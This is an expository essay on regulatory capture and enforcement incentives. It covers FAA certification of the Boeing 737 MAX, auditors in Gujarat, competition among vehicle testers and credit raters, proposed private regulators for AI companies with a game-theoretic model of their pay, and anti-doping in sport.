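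The other three are better candidates for capture because the FAA knew what it was deciding. But the rules allowed exemptions for new versions of old aircraft, specialists are sometimes wrong, and the decision after the first crash may have been bad judgement, so the argument for capture depends on the pattern. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts on lightning protection for the 787. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 56 percent of employees in the certification service said that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. The survey shows only what employees believed, though they were well placed to notice such influence.

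The evidence supports a finding of weak capture in some decisions, but strong capture is much less plausible. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, although pilots, airlines and manufacturers deserve part of the credit. The committee blamed "regulatory capture", but it examined only Boeing's delegation programme, so its evidence can't show whether the FAA treated other manufacturers more strictly. The international panel did find that it seemed uncommon elsewhere for a manufacturer to accept its own certification plans, as Boeing did, though the panel had not checked every company.

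Laffont and Tirole's model fits the authorized representatives better than the FAA, because the FAA never learned the facts it would have had to hide. At least four representatives knew about the 10-second test, and none told the FAA. Becker and Stigler wanted inspectors to have jobs too valuable to risk by misbehaving, but a representative might risk his job at Boeing by reporting a problem. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

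Some of the representatives did raise concerns inside Boeing. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and another warned in 2016 about faulty readings after a test flight. Their colleagues dismissed or failed to resolve these concerns, and Boeing's procedures made it hard for representatives to contact the FAA directly. A rule requiring them to report such concerns to the FAA might have helped, even without other changes to their jobs.

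### Too few engineers, or too little information?

The FAA had 24 engineers to oversee 1,500 representatives, or more than 60 for each engineer. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general still found a shortage of engineering resources two years after the second crash. More engineers would probably have asked more questions about MCAS, but they might still have missed what Boeing left out. The years-long shortage may also reflect the industry's influence over budgets.

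The FAA also depends on manufacturers' knowledge. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* (2026), a travel blog post, reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. The FAA has delegated work to industry for more than fifty years, and regulators in other countries do the same. To repeat all of Boeing's analysis, the FAA would need a staff nearly as large as Boeing's. Some dependence is therefore unavoidable, and safety improved for decades under this arrangement.

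Dependence can also lead officials to see problems as the industry does. James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this cultural capture. It is hard to prove under their test, because officials may absorb an industry's outlook without the industry trying to influence them.

A third explanation is that Congress wanted more delegation. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on reforming certification. The resulting committee had co-chairs from the FAA and Boeing, and the FAA used its recommendations to expand delegation. In 2017, the unions representing FAA staff warned that a profit-making company would not always judge its own designs correctly. In October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, another law pushed the agency to delegate more. An agency that delegates because Congress told it to is doing its job, so if there was capture here, it was of the legislature,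 which is closer to what Stigler described.

The inspector general's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed established procedures, but that weaknesses in those procedures led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. This is some evidence against the idea that officials broke their own rules to help Boeing, though it leaves open who shaped those rules.

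Deception is the best-supported single explanation of how MCAS won approval. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged. The settlement totalled more than $2.5 billion, but most of that was compensation to airlines. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, within the range of what Boeing stood to lose on the Southwest contract if the FAA had required simulators. By Becker's formula, a fine of that size would hardly deter deception even if detection were certain.

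The grounding cost far more, over $18 billion by Boeing's estimate in early 2020. The prospect of such a cost did not deter anyone, probably because the people involved did not expect a crash. When one engineer asked in 2016 whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue, a colleague replied that he did not think so. Penalties do little to deter people who don't believe they are taking a risk, so a regulator needs its own access to the facts.

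### Regulators who take industry jobs

Officials may also favour companies that could hire them later. Ali Bahrami, the FAA manager who co-chaired the 2012 committee, joined the aerospace industry's trade association the following year and returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety. A career like this can bring expertise to an agency as well as sympathy for the industry, and one example isn't enough to show which matters more.

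Larger studies contradict the simple capture account. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, through 284 cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the commission had generally been tougher. Winning difficult cases shows future employers how good a lawyer is. The study did find some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

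In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found the opposite pattern at the American patent office. Examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other likely employers. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications.

The difference may depend on what the future employer wants. A law firm benefits from hiring a feared prosecutor and gets more clients when enforcement is tough, while a firm that applies for patents wants approvals. Aircraft certification seems closer to patent examination, but neither study covers aviation. Boeing's authorized representatives faced this conflict without changing jobs, since they already worked for the company they were checking.

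### Tighter rules and returned powers

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which responds to both deception and regulatory capture. It requires manufacturers to disclose information about safety-critical systems, gives the FAA a say in choosing authorized representatives, and forbids companies to interfere with those representatives' work. It also bans bonuses to FAA employees for meeting certification deadlines.

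The act also gave Boeing two years to certify any further versions of the MAX without a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing missed the deadline for the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and Congress removed it in December 2022 in return for other safety improvements. Peltzman's model predicts this as public anger fades, although legislators could also argue that pilots would be safer with the same controls on every MAX.

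The FAA took back the issuing of airworthiness certificates from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after defects in production. These certificates confirm that each finished aircraft is safe and matches its approved design. In August 2023 FAA officials tried to let Boeing issue them again. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the officials had no objective criteria for the decision, that problems on the 737 were increasing, and that the case for the 787 was based on three inspections.

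On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts. It blamed Boeing's poor training and supervision, and named the FAA's ineffective inspections and audits as a contributing cause. The failure was in the routine checking of factory work, and involved neither MCAS nor any deception of the FAA about the design.

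The FAA responded by limiting production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month. Such a limit can hurt a manufacturer far more than the agency's earlier fines. Boeing had paid $12 million, less than the price of one aircraft, in a 2015 settlement that closed 13 investigations. The production limit had little direct effect at first, because Boeing built fewer than 38 a month for most of 2024 anyway. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

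The previous month the FAA had also begun letting Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, with the two taking alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) said that it and Boeing had found comparable production quality over eight months. From 20 July Boeing could again issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, while FAA inspectors continued to monitor the factories. Boeing still can't approve the designs of the MAX 7 and MAX 10 by itself.

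Eight months of results are much better evidence than three inspections. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing their work with its own, and they may be less careful when it isn't. Planted defects, like the planted breaches in Rahman's scheme, would better test whether they keep looking.

Checking finished aircraft could have caught one fault in the MAX, though not the flaw in MCAS, which was part of the approved design. An alert was supposed to warn pilots when the plane's two angle sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and an authorized representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

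## Inspectors who compete for clients: auditors in Gujarat and regulators for AI

A client who can choose, pay and dismiss an outside inspector has much the same power over him as an employer would, even though he looks more independent than Boeing's authorized representatives. Outside auditors check company accounts, food, timber and carbon credits, and the businesses they check usually hire them. Some researchers want AI companies to have private regulators as well.

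### Auditors who work for the polluter

Gujarat, in western India, produces about a fifth of the country's registered manufacturing output and contains the country's two most polluted industrial clusters. Pollution rules there limit competition, since a textile mill that cleans its waste water has higher costs than a rival that does not. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the board's inspections were failing, and ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits the plant in three seasons, measures its pollution and reports to the plant and the board.

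The scheme had safeguards on paper. The board certified the auditors and reviewed their certificates every two years. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose his certificate for filing a false report. But a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800) to carry out, while plants paid 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a formal review.

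Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have this kind of audit. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a two-year treatment with four parts:

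- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use him.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

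The colleges normally audited a more polluting class of plant, so they knew the work but did not compete for the same clients.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. For fine particles in smoke, the share of readings just below the legal limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it) was as follows:

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
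|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73 percent | 19 percent |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39 percent | 14 percent |

The auditors plants hired put 7 percent of their readings above the limit, while the colleges put 59 percent above it. Across all pollutants, these auditors wrongly reported 29 percent of readings as legal. The treatment lowered that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

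Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants the researchers assigned to them than at plants that hired them. Honesty therefore depended much more on the terms of the job than on who did it. Hurwicz's solution of finding people who refuse bribes on principle may be unnecessary for this kind of work.

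Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the treatment group jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. But it can't have been the only motive, because taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than the old practice, and the difference between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500 rupees. Auditors probably also feared losing future assignments or their certificates. A higher flat fee alone would probably have achieved little, because an unchecked auditor can keep the money and invent the readings.

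### Did the plants get cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues surveyed both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. The reduction was almost entirely in water pollution and occurred at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The board's penalties explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10 percent of cases, compared with more than 70 percent when the reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits raised the chance of detection for every polluter, but only the worst were likely to be penalized this severely if detected.

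The size of the average fall depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

By a tentative estimate, the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner surroundings. The estimate of the plants' costs covers only equipment, and the value of cleaner water is uncertain. The trial also lasted just two years. Auditors and colleges that meet in the same plants for a decade might start to collude, and nobody was repeating the colleges' readings to check them.

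### Car owners and bond issuers

The Gujarat trial compared two ways of hiring auditors but did not vary how many auditors competed for each plant. Evidence on competition comes from vehicle tests and credit ratings, though nobody assigned competitors at random in either market.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28,001,355 emission tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State, most of which also repair cars. A driver whose car passes may come back for years of repairs, so leniency can be profitable even when the test itself earns little. Mechanics can adjust an older car to pass for a day, or test a cleaner car in its place. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed.

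Each additional competitor nearby, up to the sixth, led a facility to pass more cars, though the increase was smaller each time. Facilities with many competitors were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New facilities were the most lenient, probably because they had few regular customers and could not attract more by cutting prices, which the state controlled. The entry of new firms lowered standards here, whereas David Friedman expected it to keep protection agencies honest.

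Bennett and colleagues think cleaner cars in crowded districts are unlikely to explain their result, because competition raised pass rates most for the cars whose tests were easiest to manipulate. Facilities also responded only to neighbours that could take their customers. These checks make the result more convincing, though the districts may still differ in some hidden way.

States can avoid this competition by testing vehicles themselves. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, found that 27 states licensed multiple private firms to test vehicles, while 11 ran their own facilities. One state used both systems, and another licensed a private monopoly. A state employee has no repair business to protect, although a driver can still offer him a bribe.

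Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate the risk of default, and a better rating lets them borrow more cheaply. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated this business, but a rival, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) compared industries where Fitch's share grew quickly with those where it grew slowly. In real estate, for example, its average share rose from 17 percent in the late 1990s to 42 percent in the early 2000s, while in air, sea and road transport it rose only from 12 to 15 percent.

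Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to bond prices and worse at predicting default. In one estimate, when Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's considered speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe. The ratio was only 2.2 when Fitch's share was high.

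Becker and Milbourn found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which is evidence that Fitch had not simply expanded where default was harder to predict. They also repeated the analysis with market shares projected from Fitch's position in 1995, which later events could not have influenced. Their interpretation is still disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) contrasts it with the view that agencies value their reputations too much to inflate ratings.

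*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that the two older agencies rated governments higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained it. DBRS itself seems to have been fairly lenient. Pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business.

### Why competition can lower standards

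In all three markets, the client who chooses and pays the inspector wants a favourable verdict, and the people who need an accurate one have no say. Competition strengthens the inspector's incentive to please the client. Becker and Stigler's formula compares an inspector's job premium R with the bribe b and the chance q of being caught. The bribe can be the client's future business instead of money. An inspector without rivals keeps a client he refuses to please, but one with many rivals loses him, so competition raises b. It also cuts profits, which lowers R.

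Suppose an inspector earns 100 a year from a client, expects to keep the client for five years if he is lenient, and stands to lose other work worth 2,000 if he is caught lying. With a one in five chance of being caught, lying gains him 500 × 0.8 = 400 on average and costs him 2,000 × 0.2 = 400. If new rivals halve the value of his other work, his average loss falls to 200 while his average gain stays at 400, so lying becomes profitable.

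The fall in R probably affected the credit agencies more than the rise in b. Nearly every company that Fitch rated also had ratings from both older agencies, so few clients had left them. But a reputation for accuracy is worth less to an agency that must share future business with a third firm. Defaults are also rare and may come years after the rating, which makes q small.

Competition could raise standards if the client wanted accuracy. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed most where the agency paid by the companies had the most business at stake.

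### A market for AI regulators

An AI company can gain by releasing a system before its rivals, and safety work takes time. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, argue that government agencies are too slow and too poorly funded to regulate such an industry alone. They note that in 2017 the technology company Alphabet spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion.

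They propose that governments make AI companies buy oversight from private regulators, which could be businesses or non-profits. The government would decide what results regulation must achieve, and the private regulators would work out how. One risk for commercial drones, for example, is an adversarial attack, in which somebody feeds an AI system misleading input to make it fail. The government might set an acceptable accident rate, and private regulators would compete to develop the best tests and rules for keeping drones below it. Regulators that found cheaper or better methods would win clients, and the profits would attract money and skilled people to the problem.

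The obvious danger is that companies will go to whichever regulator asks least of them, and that regulators will relax their demands to win their business. Clark and Hadfield cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings, but find private certification of medical devices and the approved regulators of British legal services more encouraging. They propose that the government regulate the private regulators directly. Because a private regulator would not set the required results, it could not lower them to attract clients and would have to compete on cost and ingenuity.

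Gujarat's old system met most of these conditions. The government set the pollution limits, certified the auditors and could decertify them. The system failed because the board hardly ever checked the auditors' work. Under Clark and Hadfield's proposal, AI companies would choose and pay their regulators, as the plants chose and paid their auditors, so the proposal's success depends almost entirely on how well the government checks the results.

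A government can judge regulators by their results when accidents are frequent, but this is hard when disasters are rare. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 percent and a lax one lets it rise to 2 percent. The strict regulator has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the lax one has an 82 percent chance. A government that looked only at results would seldom be able to tell them apart.

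### A model with two kinds of regulator

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, examine how a government should pay private regulators in such a market. Their model has 50 regulators, 50 AI companies, and a government that sets the regulators' pay in advance. Before the companies act, each regulator decides whether to be high-quality or low-quality. A low-quality regulator never catches an unsafe company. A high-quality one spends 1 unit more on staff and tools and, in the main example, catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time.

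The companies see which kind of regulator they face before they act. They follow one of three strategies: always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the regulator is high-quality. Two companies then race for a prize. An unsafe company works one and a half times as fast as a safe one, but has a 60 percent chance of a disaster that destroys its gains. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

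If the prize is worth 100 per unit of time, an unsafe company that faces a safe rival and a low-quality regulator expects 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60. Two safe companies have an even chance of winning and each pay 1 for safety, so they expect 49. The same reasoning, with the assumption that two unsafe companies earn nothing if the regulator catches both, gives these average payoffs for one company:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
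|---|---|---|
| Low-quality regulator, company is safe | 49 | −1 |
| Low-quality regulator, company is unsafe | 60 | 30 |
| High-quality regulator, company is safe | 49 | 39 |
| High-quality regulator, company is unsafe | 44 | 19 |

With a low-quality regulator, the companies face the two runners' dilemma and end up with 30 each instead of 49. With a high-quality regulator, each company does better by being safe. Bova and colleagues use the term "dilemma zone" for the conditions in which society would prefer safe companies but competition makes them unsafe.

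Regulators and companies in the model arrive at their strategies by experiment and imitation, without having to work any of this out. Now and then one of them tries a different strategy. Others in its group compare its average payoff with their own, and the more its payoff exceeds theirs, the more likely they are to copy it. Experiments are so rare that a new strategy either takes over its group or dies out before the next one appears, so each group nearly always has a single strategy. Regulators have two possible strategies and companies have three, which makes six combinations, and Bova and colleagues calculate how much time the market spends in each.

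This is a simple case of selection on enforcers. High-quality regulators become more common only if they earn more than low-quality ones, regardless of how much they benefit everyone else.

### Why paying for catches fails

A government could pay a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company, which Bova and colleagues call a bounty incentive. Under their alternative, the vigilant incentive, every regulator receives its pay unless it fails to catch an unsafe company. With pay of 1.2, regulators earn the following:

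| What companies do | Bounty: high-quality | Bounty: low-quality | Vigilant: high-quality | Vigilant: low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty of 1.2 doesn't cover the cost of good inspection even when every company is unsafe, because the regulator collects it only 60 percent of the time. But a larger bounty doesn't solve the problem. If the government paid 2, a high-quality regulator would earn 0.2 while companies were unsafe, and other regulators would start to copy it. Companies would then learn to be safe whenever they faced such a regulator. With nobody to catch, a high-quality regulator would lose 1 on each company, so regulators would stop investing, and companies would become unsafe again. The bounty hunters in the earlier example had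 the same problem.

Bova and colleagues add two practical objections to bounties. Regulators, like other inspectors paid by results, might report violations that never happened. Bounties could also set regulators against AI companies, which employ some of the keenest advocates of safety, and make it harder for the two sides to agree on what is dangerous.

The vigilant incentive rewards deterrence. If companies behave only under a high-quality regulator, that regulator keeps its pay and earns a net 0.2, while a low-quality one misses the breaches and gets nothing. The pay has to exceed the extra cost of good inspection, which is 1 here.

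The scheme still has weaknesses. If companies become safe regardless of who watches them, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 for doing nothing. Regulators then grow complacent, and unsafe companies can return. If companies are always unsafe, a high-quality regulator loses money, because it keeps its pay only if it catches both competitors, which happens just 36 percent of the time. The market therefore alternates between good and bad periods, though it spends much more time with high-quality regulators than it would under bounties.

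Gujarat's bonus avoided one fault of each scheme by rewarding auditors when their readings matched the repeat reading, whether the plant was clean or dirty. An auditor gained nothing by inventing pollution and could not earn the full amount without visiting the plant.

### What the government has to know

To withdraw a regulator's pay, the government must discover what the regulator missed. Bova and colleagues assume that it always does, and conclude that governments need a strong capacity to monitor AI companies themselves. A small change to the model shows how much depends on this. Let m be the chance that the government discovers a missed breach, and g the regulator's pay. When companies respond to the regulator's quality, a high-quality regulator earns g − 1 and a low-quality one keeps g(1 − m) on average. Good inspection pays only if

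g × m > 1.

Becker's condition applies again, with the lost pay as the fine. At a pay of 1.2, the government must discover more than 83 percent of the breaches that low-quality regulators miss. High-quality regulators themselves catch 60 percent, so a government that could do this might not need them. If the government repeated only a fifth of the checks, as in Gujarat, and each repeat were conclusive, the pay would have to exceed 5, five times the extra cost of good inspection. The government could also fine regulators for missed breaches as well as withholding their pay, but a small regulator may have few assets to lose.

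The model also matches companies with regulators, so it leaves out the freedom to choose a lenient one, which did the damage in New York. In the example, a company whose rival is safe expects 60 under a low-quality regulator and 49 under a high-quality one. If both sets of payoffs are in the same units, it would pay up to 11 extra for the low-quality regulator, far more than the government's 1.2. Its rival would reason the same way, and both would end up with 30. Bova and colleagues accept that companies are likely to pay more to regulators they expect to be favourable, but they do not model capture. Their argument for vigilant pay is therefore more convincing when the government assigns regulators than in the open market that Clark and Hadfield propose.

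Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government agency that has the same 60 percent detection rate. The agency deters every unsafe company in the dilemma zone, but it also slows companies when society would gain from letting them take risks. Private regulators slow such companies less, because they stop investing in inspection when it fails to change companies' behaviour. The comparison assumes that an agency never relaxes its effort, and Boeing's history makes that doubtful.

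Whether to strengthen regulators also depends on whose losses count. In the basic model, a disaster harms only the company that causes it. A company that works four times as fast as a safe one, with a 50 percent risk of disaster, still produces twice as much as the safe one on average, so stopping it counts as over-regulation. Bova and colleagues point out that real disasters could also harm the public and other companies, and that over-regulation no longer matters much once this harm is large enough. It may then be worth giving regulators higher pay and better tools.

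### From proposals to practice

California has considered bills on private oversight of AI. One of them, SB 813, was close to Clark and Hadfield's idea when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025. The state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI systems and could withdraw that approval. Certification would be voluntary, but a certificate would help developers defend themselves in court if their system injured somebody. This would give developers a reason to seek a certificate, but also a reason to look for the organisation that granted one most easily.

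The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require auditors to register with a state agency and would let the public report their misconduct. Registration makes it easier to exclude an auditor caught lying, but Gujarat's certificates did little good without regular checks.

The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to embed outside evaluators. An evaluator working inside a company can see far more than one who visits three days a year, and would be harder to mislead the way Boeing misled the FAA. But he would depend on the company for access, and if it could choose, pay and replace him, he would have the same reasons to be lenient as the auditors Gujarat's plants hired. Several companies could contribute to a common fund that pays the evaluators, and an outside body could assign them to companies and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Random assignment would be harder than in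 Gujarat, because few people can evaluate the most advanced AI systems, and many of these people have worked for the companies that build them.

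## Anti-doping in sport

While an honest auditor in Gujarat could measure what came out of a chimney, an athlete who dopes can change the evidence before the tester arrives by switching drugs, taking less or stopping in time. The example of 1,000 firms did not include the cost of this kind of evasion.

### Paying to hide

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that the highest possible fine is not always best when offenders can spend resources to lower their chance of detection. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, explains that a heavier penalty deters some people but also gives those who still break the rule a reason to spend more on concealment. That spending produces nothing of value, and Sanchirico thinks it is substantial compared with what governments spend on detection.

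Suppose 100 athletes face tests that catch a doper 20 percent of the time. For a fee of 15, a doctor will reduce that to 10 percent. Doping is worth 50 to forty of the athletes, 30 to another ten and nothing to the rest, and each doper does 40 of harm to other people. If the dopers' own gains don't count, doubling the fine has these effects:

| | Fine of 100 | Fine of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes who dope | 50 | 40 |
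| Harm to others | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Spending on concealment | 0 | 600 |
| Total cost | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| Dopers caught | 10 | 4 |

At the lower fine, the doctor saves an athlete 10 on average and charges 15, so nobody hires him. At the higher fine, he saves an athlete 20, and every remaining doper hires him. Doping falls by a fifth, but the number of dopers caught falls by more than half, so judging the policy by positive tests would make it look much more effective than it was.

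The higher fine reduces the total cost only if

(athletes deterred) × (harm per doper) > (remaining dopers) × (concealment cost per doper).

Here the left side is 400 and the right side is 600. The fine would have been worthwhile if it had deterred more than fifteen athletes instead of ten, with forty still doping. It would also have been worthwhile if the doctor had charged more than 20, because nobody would then have hired him.

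Costs can also rise over time. The testers need a better test to get back to a 20 percent chance of detection, and the doctor then looks for a better way around that test. Both sides may pay more each year for the same chance of detection.

Sanchirico argues that punishing concealment as well gives people who still conceal a reason to hide the concealment, and so on without end. To deter every layer, each cover-up would need a heavier penalty than whatever it covered up, and courts can hardly tell the layers apart. He would keep such penalties but rely more on making concealment less effective. For example, if prosecutors offer deals in return for evidence, conspirators secretly keep copies of documents, so destroying the originals achieves less. Enforcement has to reduce the protection evaders get from each extra unit of effort, because if it only makes concealment harder, they may try harder.

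Storing samples and retesting them years later can make it harder for a doctor to help athletes avoid detection. If retests meant that the doctor could reduce the chance of detection only to 15 percent, his help would save an athlete 10 at the higher fine, so nobody would pay his fee of 15. The International Olympic Committee keeps samples for ten years, and it caught more than a hundred athletes by retesting samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games.

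### EPO and its tests

EPO is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Drug companies began selling a synthetic version in the late 1980s, mainly for patients with kidney disease, and endurance athletes soon started using it. No test could yet distinguish it from the natural hormone. In 1997 cycling's world federation set a ceiling on the proportion of red cells in a rider's blood and stopped riders above it from racing for two weeks. The ceiling limited how much EPO riders could take, but it also showed them how high they could raise their red cell levels and still be allowed to race.

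Laboratories first used a test for EPO itself at the Sydney Olympics in 2000. It distinguished the synthetic hormone from the natural one by small differences in electrical charge. Some athletes switched to smaller doses, which left the body sooner, and others went back to transfusions of their own blood, which the test could not detect.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the rules for most international sport, responded in 2009 with the athlete biological passport, a record of an athlete's blood values over months and years. Experts check it for changes that doping would explain better than illness or training at altitude. Because the passport tracks a drug's effects, it can expose a drug that no laboratory has a test for. But in a 2011 trial, Michael Ashenden and colleagues gave ten volunteers small doses of EPO for up to twelve weeks, and the passport software flagged none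 of them.

Russian officials evaded drug tests by swapping urine samples. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, laboratory staff passed dopers' samples through a hole in the wall at night. Security officers opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and the staff replaced the contents with clean urine that the athletes had provided months earlier. The Canadian lawyer Richard McLaren, who investigated for WADA, reported in 2016 that more than 1,000 Russian athletes in over 30 sports had been involved in or had benefited from schemes to hide doping. The state had also captured the enforcer, since the laboratory was working for the state whose athletes it tested.

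The swapping became public because the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, moved to the United States and told reporters. The cyclist Lance Armstrong survived years of testing and lost his titles in 2012 after former teammates testified against him. Both cases support Sanchirico's advice to exploit the weakness of conspiracies, though conspiracies whose members kept quiet would not have become known.

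### How many athletes dope?

In 2011 Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at the World Athletics Championships in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. They used a method that assigns each athlete a question by chance. In a typical version, the athlete thinks of somebody's birthday. If it falls in the first ten days of a month, he answers a harmless question, such as whether the birthday is in the first half of the year. Otherwise he says whether he has doped in the past twelve months. Nobody else knows which question he answered, so a yes does not incriminate him.

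Researchers can still work out the overall rate. If 46 athletes in 100 say yes, about 17 of them are probably answering the harmless question, since a third of the athletes get it and half of those say yes. That leaves 29 yes answers from the 67 athletes asked about doping, so about 43 percent have doped.

The medical review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* gives the main survey estimates and the test results from the same events. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* gives the more cautious minimum figures:

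| | Survey estimate | Minimum estimate | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Championships | 43.6 percent | 30 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Pan-Arab Games | 57.1 percent | 45 percent | 3.6 percent |

Andrea Petróczi and colleagues reached much lower figures in *Hidden figures*, using answers from a second survey at the same events. That survey showed athletes several questions, only one of them about doping, and asked only how many they would answer yes to. If there are four harmless questions and half of all people would answer yes to each, the average count without doping is 2, and the excess over 2 is the doping rate. But if only 47 percent would answer yes to each, the estimate comes out 12 percentage points too low. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* defends the original estimates and argues that the second set of answers is equally compatible with a high rate.

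With the first method, some athletes may have misunderstood the instructions or ticked a box at random. Random answers pull the estimate towards 50 percent. Nearly four in five athletes would have had to answer at random to turn a true rate of 20 percent into an estimate of 43.6 percent, and random answers alone could not raise an estimate to 57.1 percent. Other mistakes could have inflated the figures, so the minimum estimates are safer. Even if only 10 percent of the athletes in Daegu had doped, that would be twenty times the share of positive tests.

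Part of the gap is to be expected, because the survey asked about a whole year and every prohibited substance or method, while a test finds only what is detectable on the day. On these figures, one test in Daegu caught between one in 60 and one in 90 of the athletes who had doped that year. With ten independent tests a year, a doper's yearly chance of detection would be between 11 and 16 percent. If the penalty is a four-year ban, the expected loss would be about half a year's income. By Becker's condition, doping would then pay for anyone whose income it raised by more than about half, and finishing first instead of tenth often raises an athlete's income by much more than that.

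### An arms race with steady results

WADA-accredited laboratories analysed about 278,000 samples in 2019, and slightly more in 2023. Just under 1 percent contained a prohibited substance, compared with 1 to 2 percent in many earlier years. Somewhat more than half of the 2019 findings, about 1,500, led to a violation. Some of the others came from athletes with a medical exemption.

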